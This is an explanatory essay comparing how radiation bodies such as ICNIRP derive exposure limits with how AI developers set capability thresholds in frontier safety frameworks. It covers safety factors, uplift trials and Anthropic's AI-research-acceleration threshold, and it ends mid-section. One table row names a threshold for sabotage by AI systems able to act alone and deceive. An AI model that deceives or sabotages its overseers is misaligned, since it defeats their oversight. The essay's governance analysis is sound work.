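# Setting AI capability thresholds the way radiation bodies set exposure limits

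## Who sets radiation limits and who sets AI capability thresholds

Radiation protection bodies set numerical limits on how much radiation people may receive. For the radio waves that phones, Wi-Fi routers and broadcast masts emit, many countries adopt limits from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP). This committee of scientists works out the lowest exposure at which harm begins and sets its limits below that point. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies with a loosely similar purpose. Most of these policies name abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. People in both fields have to set thresholds while the science is incomplete and partly disputed. Radiation bodies have been doing this for decades longer, so AI developers and regulators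 may be able to borrow some steps of their method.

### Radio waves and heat

Light, radio waves and X-rays are all electromagnetic radiation, which carries energy in packets called photons. The higher the frequency, the more energy each photon has. X-ray and gamma-ray photons have enough energy to knock electrons off atoms, which can damage DNA directly, so physicists call this radiation ionizing and radiation with less energy per photon non-ionizing. ICNIRP's *Principles for Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2020) puts the boundary at 10 electronvolts per photon (an electronvolt is a unit of energy used at the scale of single atoms). Visible light, infrared, most ultraviolet light and the radiofrequency band, which runs from 100 kilohertz to 300 gigahertz (GHz), fall below it. A photon at the top of the radiofrequency band carries about 0.001 electronvolts, roughly eight thousand times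 less than the boundary. A more powerful transmitter sends out more photons but doesn't increase the energy of each one.

The main established harm of radio waves is heating. ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) explains that inside the body, the wave's electric field moves charged particles and rotates water molecules, which have a positive and a negative end. These collide with their neighbours and produce heat. Strong fields below about 10 MHz can also stimulate nerves, and brief, very intense pulses can make cell membranes leak. Because heating depends on how much power the tissue absorbs, the central quantity is the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). Above 6 GHz the waves barely penetrate the body, so ICNIRP uses the power absorbed per square metre instead.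 The main scientific dispute in the field is whether radio waves too weak to heat tissue appreciably also do harm, above all by causing cancer.

Ionizing radiation calls for a different style of protection because its damage can add up over a lifetime. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the older body for that part of the spectrum, therefore wants every exposure kept as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, even when it is already under the dose limit. ICNIRP based its own principles on that model and keeps the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for any effect that has no threshold. But where an effect has a threshold and the limit is well below it, ICNIRP holds that reducing exposure further has no health benefit. This makes radio waves a closer match than X-rays for a system built on thresholds.

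### The bodies behind a radio-wave limit

No single organisation both develops a radio-wave limit from research and makes it law. ICNIRP advises on limits but has no power to enforce them. The International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies, chartered it in 1992, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization and the European Union formally recognise it. It excludes scientists with commercial interests from membership, and its advice covers only health. ICNIRP writes that a complete system of protection must also weigh social and economic considerations, but it leaves that to governments.

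A second set of limits comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. Its International Committee on Electromagnetic Safety sets standards for frequencies from 0 to 300 GHz, according to *Radiofrequency and Microwave Radiation*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA.

National regulators make the law. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phones, masts and other equipment that transmits radio waves. According to the FCC's *Policy on Human Exposure*, in August 1996 the agency adopted limits on field strength and power density for transmitters from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a US advisory body, and SAR limits for devices used close to the body from the 1992 IEEE standard. American law is therefore based on different expert documents from the law in countries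 that follow ICNIRP.

A limit written into law can also be challenged in court. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, held that the FCC had not given a reasoned explanation for its view that the limits protect people against harms other than cancer, and sent the matter back to the agency. The question was still unresolved in September 2026, when the FCC asked for comments on the issues the court had returned to it and the US health department began a broader inquiry. Neither inquiry changes the current rules, according to *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), a notice from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio.

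The WHO assesses the evidence. WHO's *Electromagnetic fields (300 Hz to 300 GHz)* describes the usual form of assessment as a monograph that independent scientists prepare by critically reviewing the research. The last one on radio waves dates from 1993. In 2019 the WHO commissioned a new series of reviews on possible health effects, which appeared between 2023 and 2025. More than 80 scientists carried them out, according to BERENIS (2025), a Swiss expert group that advises on the subject. Thirteen reports are out, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*, while the monograph that will draw on them is still in preparation. ICNIRP uses reviews of this kind directly in setting its limits. For its 2020 guidelines, it relied mainly on an earlier WHO draft and on reports from an EU scientific committee and the Swedish radiation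 authority, and then added newer studies.

### From harm threshold to reference level

ICNIRP follows the same steps for each kind of harm, starting by deciding which reported effects count. An effect must be harmful, since not every change in the body is an injury. It must also be substantiated, meaning that other researchers have independently verified it, the studies are of sufficient quality, and the result fits current scientific understanding.

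For each effect that passes, ICNIRP looks for the harm threshold, the lowest exposure known to cause the effect. Radio-wave research often hasn't identified one, because most experiments have used exposures far too weak to hurt anybody. ICNIRP then turns to research in related fields. For example, physiologists may have shown that warming a tissue by a certain amount injures it, even though nobody has tested a radio wave strong enough to warm it that much. ICNIRP can then use the exposure that would produce that warming as an operational threshold, a cautious substitute for the harm threshold. For heating of the whole body, it uses an operational threshold of 4 W/kg.

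Next comes a division:

harm threshold (or operational threshold) ÷ safety factor = basic restriction

The safety factor, which ICNIRP calls a reduction factor, allows for differences between people, hot or humid surroundings, errors in estimating the dose and gaps in the health research. Applying it gives the basic restriction, which is the actual limit. There are two sets of basic restrictions, and trained workers in controlled conditions may receive more than the general public, which includes infants, sick people and others who may not know they are exposed. A fetus counts as a member of the public even when the mother is at work.

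Many basic restrictions limit quantities inside the body, which are impractical to measure in everyone who walks past a mast. ICNIRP therefore calculates reference levels, which are limits on things an engineer can measure outside the body, such as the strength of the electric field where a person would stand. It calculates them for worst-case conditions, so someone exposed at the reference level will usually absorb much less than the basic restriction allows. An operator complies by meeting either one. If a site exceeds the reference level, the operator must show in some other way that exposure stays within the basic restriction.

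### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The three that matter most for a comparison with radiation limits are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

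Such a framework starts with a threat model, a specific account of how a model's ability could lead to serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body all three companies belong to, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model might help somebody cause it. Or they can start from what models can do and ask what harm might follow. Either way, the resulting scenario should specify the attacker, the tasks involved and the model abilities that would enable the attacker to succeed.

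The company derives a capability threshold from the scenario, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm in question. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm and "Critical" for models that open up an unprecedented new route. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021.

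That definition contains a baseline year but no quantity, which is typical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Most other developers describe their thresholds in words, though some numbers do appear. Anthropic, for example, will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause.

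The company runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers might measure how much the model helps novices with a task, or have the model attempt part of the task alone. A poor result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so several frameworks include promises about elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. It is often unclear in advance which results would show whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and its policy relies instead on written arguments that the risk is under control.

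When a model reaches a threshold, its developer must apply the required safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's safeguards include automated filters on conversations, vetting of users who need exemptions from those filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company has placed at that level. Constantin (2026) had reported that August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

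### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Companies adopted these frameworks by choice, and much of their content is still voluntary. Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary, and it now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. It declines to commit to the second list unilaterally because, it argues, if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

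Some of the structure now has legal backing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Both regimes decide which models they cover partly by the amount of computing used in training.

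Neither text specifies what the thresholds should be. The FCC adopted SAR limits that an outside committee had worked out, and every phone maker had to meet the same ones. SB 53 instead holds each developer to thresholds it sets for itself, so two companies can comply fully with different thresholds.

A company's best-known safety document is not always the one with legal force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match California's SB 53 and the European code. It says that its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California could not necessarily enforce a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

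### Which steps could carry over

No published work appears to compare the two methods step by step, so most conclusions about the parallel have to be inferred from separate writing on each. The Frontier Model Forum lists nuclear energy, finance, national security and aviation as sources of ideas for frontier AI frameworks. Its nuclear example concerns plant engineering, where analysts can estimate risk from records of how often components fail, not limits on the radiation a person absorbs.

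On that reading, some of the steps correspond fairly well. A threat model partly serves the same purpose as ICNIRP's decision about which effects count. A capability evaluation resembles a reference level because both substitute something measurable for the thing that matters. The safety factor is harder to match when the threshold is a sentence, with no number to divide.

An exposure limit is a ceiling, whereas a capability threshold is closer to a trigger for safeguards, because a company may build and sell a model that has crossed it so long as those safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds, one for the ability that makes extra safeguards necessary and another for deciding whether a model with those safeguards is acceptable to train further or release. ICNIRP's basic restriction is more like the second, so a developer who wanted to borrow from ICNIRP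 might do better to start with that threshold than with the list of dangerous abilities.

The hazards also differ. Frontier frameworks have to cover models that do not exist yet, and the forum stresses that much of the danger comes from people who mean to misuse them. Attackers will look for a way around any safeguard they meet. How much a radio wave heats tissue does not depend on anyone's intentions, which is largely why ICNIRP can measure it once and apply the result everywhere.

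## Finding the level at which harm begins

ICNIRP's operational threshold of 4 W/kg for heating of the whole body started out as a temperature.

### From one degree to 4 W/kg

Core temperature, the temperature deep in the abdomen and brain, averages about 37°C and can vary by up to 1°C over a day. When the body gains heat, blood vessels in the skin widen and sweating starts, which usually keeps the rise small. Once the rise passes about 1°C, people are more likely to have accidents, and at core temperatures above 40°C they can die of heat stroke.

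ICNIRP looked for the lowest radio-wave exposure that causes harm of this kind, but nobody had established one. Strong fields had occasionally caused severe injury. Harm appeared only where core temperature had risen by more than 1°C, and even then ICNIRP saw "no clear evidence of a specific threshold". It therefore adopted a 1°C rise from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional association whose guidance on heat at work aims to keep workers within 1°C of normal core temperature.

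ICNIRP's 1°C threshold is operational because it is borrowed. No one has shown that warming by exactly 1°C harms a person, and ICNIRP notes that the bodily changes at that level are part of normal temperature control. Harm has been found above roughly that level, so ICNIRP treats 1°C as the point where harm begins.

The next step is to convert the temperature rise into absorbed power per kilogram of body mass. Modelling, together with experiments on several species, predicts that an adult must absorb about 6 W/kg for at least an hour to warm by 1°C. For comparison, an adult's own metabolism produces about 1 W/kg at rest and 12 W/kg when running. Children would need to absorb more than adults to warm by the same amount, because they lose heat more efficiently. Few direct measurements support these predictions, so ICNIRP uses a lower figure of 4 W/kg, averaged over 30 minutes. This takes a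 third off the modelled figure before ICNIRP divides by a safety factor of 10 for workers and 50 for the public.

The 6 W/kg prediction assumes someone naked and resting in a room at 28°C. A labourer in a heavy jacket on a hot day can shed less heat. Health depends mainly on how hot the body gets, but ICNIRP limits the rise in temperature because it has no control over weather, clothing or work. The same rise could be pleasant for someone cold and harmful for someone already overheating. ICNIRP relies on the safety factor to cover that variation.

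ICNIRP knew of no research on how frequencies above 6 GHz affect core temperature, so it kept 4 W/kg and checked the figure against an experiment with infrared radiation. There, 1,260 watts per square metre on one side of the body raised core temperature by 1°C. For a 70 kg adult with one square metre of skin exposed, that is 1,260 ÷ 70 = 18 W/kg, over four times the adopted figure. The experiment also used a thermal blanket, which trapped heat, so an uncovered person would have needed even more radiation to warm by the same amount.

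### Heat in one part of the body

A phone held to the ear can warm a small patch of tissue without changing core temperature, so ICNIRP also sets a harm threshold for local heating. Tissue damage can begin between 41°C and 43°C and gets worse with time. ICNIRP treats 41°C as potentially harmful and subtracts each tissue type's normal temperature to find how much warming to allow. Skin, muscle and other cooler tissues normally stay below about 36°C, so ICNIRP allows them a rise of 5°C. Deep tissues in the head and torso can reach 38.5°C, and ICNIRP allows them a rise of 2°C.

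| Part of the body | Rise used as the threshold | Absorbed power used to represent it | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 1°C in core temperature | 4 W/kg | The whole body, 30 minutes |
| Head and torso | 2°C in deep tissue, 5°C in cooler tissue | 20 W/kg | 10 grams of tissue, 6 minutes |
| Limbs | 5°C | 40 W/kg | 10 grams of tissue, 6 minutes |

The testes don't fit this scheme. Sperm production falls with even slight warming, including the rise of up to 2°C that comes from sitting down, and the effect has no apparent threshold. ICNIRP kept the 2°C figure anyway, because the drop is reversible and there is no evidence that it is large enough to impair health. Whether a harm has a threshold can therefore depend on what experts have agreed to call harm. If ICNIRP had counted any drop in sperm production, it would have had no threshold to start from.

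### Animals that stopped working for food

American limits also start from 4 W/kg, but the IEEE committee behind them relied on animal behaviour. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, John de Lorge and colleagues at a US Navy laboratory trained hungry rats and monkeys to use two levers. One lever produced a tone that signalled whether food was available, and if it was, the other delivered a pellet. Once the animals were working at a steady rate, the researchers exposed them to microwaves of different strengths, usually for 40 to 60 minutes, and compared their performance with that in sessions without exposure.

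At high enough power, the animals slowed down or stopped pressing. Across several species and frequencies, this first happened at absorbed powers of 3.2 to 8.4 W/kg, when the animals' core temperature had typically risen by about 1°C. The committee chose 4 W/kg, near the lower end of the range.

Disrupted lever-pressing is a cautious measure of harm from short-term heating. The animals recovered, and a hungry animal probably stops working for food because it is hot and uncomfortable, well before it is injured. But the experiments were small. The two that critics most often single out used eight rats and five rhesus monkeys. Nor can anyone tell from an hour of exposure what years of weaker exposure might do, which is a central complaint in a 2022 paper by scientists who reject the present limits.

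The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on a rise of about 1°C in core temperature. Neither would detect a harm unrelated to heat. ICNIRP considered reports of such harms and found none that met its tests for a substantiated effect.

### Harm with no safe level

Some harms from ionizing radiation have thresholds. Skin burns, for example, occur only after doses large enough to damage many cells. Cancer is different, because a single damaged cell can in principle grow into a tumour. The International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Specialists call this the linear no-threshold model.

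The straight line between dose and cancer risk is partly a working assumption. Survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki clearly had extra cancers at doses above roughly 100 millisieverts (the sievert is a unit of dose weighted for biological effect). At much lower doses, any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those people get anyway, and scientists still disagree about whether the line holds there.

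The radiological commission assumes there is no safe level of exposure, so it has to judge how much risk is tolerable. Its 2007 recommendations limit workers to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. Neither limit includes medical treatment or natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide.

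The commission puts the added risk of cancer, weighted for severity, at roughly 5% per sievert for the whole population, so 1 millisievert adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. For adult workers the figure is closer to 4% per sievert. A worker who received the full 20 millisieverts every year for 50 years would accumulate one sievert and an added risk of about 4%, which is far from harmless. The limit marks where regular exposure becomes unacceptable, and the separate rule to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable should keep most people far below it.

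Nuclear regulators sometimes express this kind of judgement as a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in Britain a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

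### Whether AI harm has a threshold

ICNIRP's reasoning about heat depends on three premises:

1. Below some level of exposure, the harm does not happen.
2. Researchers can locate that level, or a cautious substitute for it.
3. They understand the mechanism well enough to apply the result to people and situations that nobody has tested.

If all three hold, a limit set below that level protects everyone. Each seems less likely to hold for AI, at least where the danger is misuse.

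For a single attacker, there may well be a threshold. If a plan fails only at one step that needs expert skill, a slightly better model could make it succeed by helping with that step. But a company releases a model to millions of people, who vary in skill, money and persistence, and each improvement could enable a few more of them to succeed where they would have failed. Across the whole population, risk probably rises gradually with the model's ability, much as cancer risk is assumed to rise with radiation dose. Koessler and colleagues describe release decisions in these terms. In their example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

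This would make a capability threshold more like a dose limit for X-rays than a limit on heating. Staying below it wouldn't eliminate the risk, and there could be good reason to reduce the risk further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the first point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that nobody can bring the risks of AI to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small.

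The mechanism is also less stable than the heating of tissue. The harm a model ability causes depends on who uses it, how well potential victims can defend themselves and what other models are available. Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence. An ability that is dangerous today could become much less dangerous after defenders have used similar models to fix their software, or more dangerous if somebody finds a way round the safeguards.

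If a developer compares each new model only with the best one already on the market, each release may add too little to cross a threshold, even though the total increase is large. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023. ICNIRP similarly limited the rise in temperature, regardless of the starting temperature. Both kinds of rule cover only what the regulated party adds, but a small addition can matter a great deal when conditions are already bad.

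### Measuring how much models help novices

Ideally, researchers would find a threshold for AI with something like a dose-response study, in which they vary the dose and record how much harm follows. Nobody can run that experiment with real attacks, but developers can give people a harmless task that requires some of the same skills and compare those who have a model's help with those who don't. The extra success from the model's help is called uplift.

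Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest such trials, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped a lot or slightly hindered.

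This trial is the nearest thing to a dose-response measurement, but it has only two doses, a model and no model. Plotting a curve would require repeating the trial with successively stronger models. Even then, it would be hard to find a single scale for models, equivalent to absorbed power for exposures, because one model may be better at planning and another at spotting mistakes in a photograph of an experiment. The result also goes out of date quickly. Measurements from the 1980s of how tissue responds to heat are still usable today, but the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

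AI developers have no related science as mature as the physiology of heat to draw on. They could perhaps base an operational threshold on evidence about where novices get stuck. They could then act once a model can reliably get people past those points, without waiting for proof that anyone could complete an attack.

### Words and numbers in Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains several kinds of thresholds, and their wording changes between versions. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, still described it as the latest in early November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic reported in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that it had updated two thresholds, for novel weapons and for automated AI research, since its previous report.

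| Threshold | Main test | Quantities given |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Hundreds of such specialists, as an example; harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Sabotage by AI systems | People rely heavily on systems with "moderate capacity" to act alone and deceive | None |
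| Automated AI research | The model can replace all research staff, or AI progress speeds up dramatically | Cost within a factor of 5; twice the baseline pace |

Whoever applies the threshold must largely decide what "significantly help" means. Anthropic doesn't specify how many more people would have to succeed, or how much faster, and it gives no baseline year for this threshold. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the 1.4-fold improvement in the trial by Hong and colleagues is significant. The test for novel weapons is somewhat more precise, because it describes the people the model would replace and what a well-funded team could then do without recruiting them.

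The company can write thresholds for its own research more easily because it knows what its staff cost and how fast its models used to improve. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic attacks, which is probably why the numbers appear in the research thresholds.

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years give an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace has doubled if a company achieves roughly that in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The policy also requires a plausible link to automation and that continuing the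 trend seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

This test is much harder to meet than a doubling of researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold improvement, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate is similar, at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the usual rate. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to discovery. The rate of discovery would then grow with the square root of labour, so tripling it would take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she puts the initial requirement at 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate for today to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

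Even with a number in the threshold, experts could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

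METR also carried out a broader study of the company that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read the same study and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have trouble checking.

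On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying that it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it observes or expects. Evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, so a company that waited for confirmation would act late. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up.

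Radiation bodies have worked with about this much uncertainty. The animal experiments gave a range of 3.2 to 8.4 W/kg, which is proportionally a little wider than METR's 1.3 to 3. The ranges differ in kind, since the first reflects variation between species and frequencies and the second reflects uncertainty about a single company. Still, the IEEE committee chose a figure near the bottom of its range, whereas Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls in the middle of METR's. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder safeguards. A threshold of, say, 1.5 times the baseline pace would serve some of the purpose of an operational threshold, and the company could have acted on it while the argument about 2 continued.

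### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

If AI harm has no natural threshold, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, as the radiological commission does for X-rays. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies write this decision down as a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company might state that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation in the United States already has a similar limit, under which the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

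To derive capability thresholds from the risk threshold, a company would map the ways a model could contribute to the harm, estimate the risk from each, and set the capability threshold at the level where the total risk exceeds the limit. It could use the same analysis to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Anthropic's original policy contained part of this idea. GovAI describes it as tying capability levels to the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. But when Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept.

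A company that fixes its limit in advance has less room to decide, when a finished model is waiting for release, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently, because it can compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. And it doesn't have to commit early to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

Koessler and colleagues also describe four difficulties. Estimating risks from AI is extremely hard. A limit based on harm alone doesn't account for AI's many beneficial uses. A company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

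A made-up example shows how hard the estimation is. Suppose ten groups a year attempt some kind of attack, and society will accept at most one additional success per thousand years because of a new AI model. The AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000. A trial with 153 participants could not detect a change that small. Developers would have to measure progress on intermediate steps, where more people succeed, and use a risk model to infer the effect on a whole attack. An error in the risk model could easily be larger than the limit.

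For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without fully determining them, and they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable. This seems right for now, though a company can still override an inconvenient estimate by appealing to other considerations. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, since most of the people who would bear it are not the company's customers or shareholders.

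## Safety factors between harm and the limit

ICNIRP sets its limits on whole-body heating by dividing 4 W/kg by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. Workers may absorb up to 0.4 W/kg and members of the public up to 0.08 W/kg, averaged over 30 minutes.

### How far the limits are from harm

A 70 kg adult exposed at ICNIRP's whole-body limit for the public absorbs 5.6 watts (70 kg × 0.08 W/kg). The same person's metabolism produces about 70 watts at rest and nearly twice that when standing, so standing adds around 12 times as much heat as exposure at the limit.

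The public limit is more than 50 times lower than the level at which harm is expected, because ICNIRP had already rounded a modelled figure of about 6 W/kg down to 4 W/kg. The public limit of 0.08 W/kg is about 75 times lower than the modelled figure, and the worker limit is about 15 times lower. ICNIRP expects that somebody would have to exceed a limit by a substantial margin to be harmed.

For heating of one part of the body, the factors are only 2 for workers and 10 for the public.

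| Exposure | Threshold | Worker limit | Public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 4 W/kg | 0.4 W/kg (÷ 10) | 0.08 W/kg (÷ 50) |
| Head and torso, local | 20 W/kg | 10 W/kg (÷ 2) | 2 W/kg (÷ 10) |
| Limbs, local | 40 W/kg | 20 W/kg (÷ 2) | 4 W/kg (÷ 10) |
| Local, above 6 GHz | 200 W/m² | 100 W/m² (÷ 2) | 20 W/m² (÷ 10) |

ICNIRP gives two reasons for the smaller local factors. The temperature of a small patch of tissue depends less on the surroundings and on the body's central control of sweating and blood flow, which varies a lot between people. Local heat damage is also medically less serious than overheating the whole body.

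The gap between worker and public limits also varies with the type of harm. The public limit is one fifth of the worker limit for heating, and half of it for electric fields that can stimulate nerves. ICNIRP may apply no safety factor where scientists know a threshold very precisely.

### What uses up the margin

The safety factor has to allow for hot surroundings, among other things, and their effect can be quantified. Laboratory animals that change their behaviour at about 4 W/kg in comfortable conditions do so at about 1 W/kg in hot air. If people respond similarly, a worker at the limit of 0.4 W/kg on a very hot day has a margin of 2.5, and a member of the public has a margin of 12.5.

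The margin also depends on body size. Jeschke, Alteköster and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of Workers Exposed to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields*, calculated what workers of different builds would absorb from the same field, at ICNIRP's reference level for 2 to 6 GHz. With a third of the body surface exposed, a worker 150 cm tall and weighing 38 kg would absorb 0.56 W/kg, 40% over the worker limit. A worker 200 cm tall and weighing 140 kg would absorb 0.26 W/kg. On the hot day above, the smaller worker's margin would be 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8.

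Measurement errors take up more of the margin. A European standard gives realistic examples of field measurements with an uncertainty of around 40%. For industrial sites, Jeschke and colleagues doubt that anyone could allow for less than 3 decibels, which is a factor of two in power. Because the entire safety factor for local exposure of workers is also two, they want workplace safety assessors to add the uncertainty to the reading before concluding that it complies. With an uncertainty of 40%, a reading would have to be below about 71% of the limit to pass, which would leave the safety factor to cover differences between people. For a government inspector to prove a violation, however, the whole range of uncertainty has to lie above the limit.

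The local safety factor looks small in other ways. A worker's limb may warm by up to 2.5°C at the limit, half the 5°C threshold, which gives a factor of 2. ICNIRP assumes limb tissue starts at 36°C or below, but Jeschke and colleagues cite research in which the deep tissue of limbs gets almost as warm as the body's core in hot surroundings. Muscle that starts at 37°C needs to warm by only 4°C to reach 41°C, where damage becomes possible, so the factor would be 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6.

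Whole-body limits protect workers better, even in an accident. Jeschke and colleagues considered a worker whose whole body is exposed to the field strength that ICNIRP allows for only one part of it. In the worst case, a small, light person would absorb 3.34 W/kg, which is more than eight times the whole-body limit but still below 4 W/kg, leaving a safety factor of 1.2.

These calculations suggest that much of the factor of 10 is needed, and that a regulator who treated it as spare room could use it up quickly. They combine unfavourable assumptions and start from a threshold that ICNIRP had already lowered, so they are not evidence that workers within the limits are being injured.

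The gaps in the science are harder to quantify. Researchers have validated the models of whole-body heating mainly against human experiments that are about 20 years old and lasted less than an hour, but the worker limits apply to shifts of any length, over decades. Jeschke and colleagues know of no good study that exposed people to levels near those limits for close to a working day.

### Why 10 and 50

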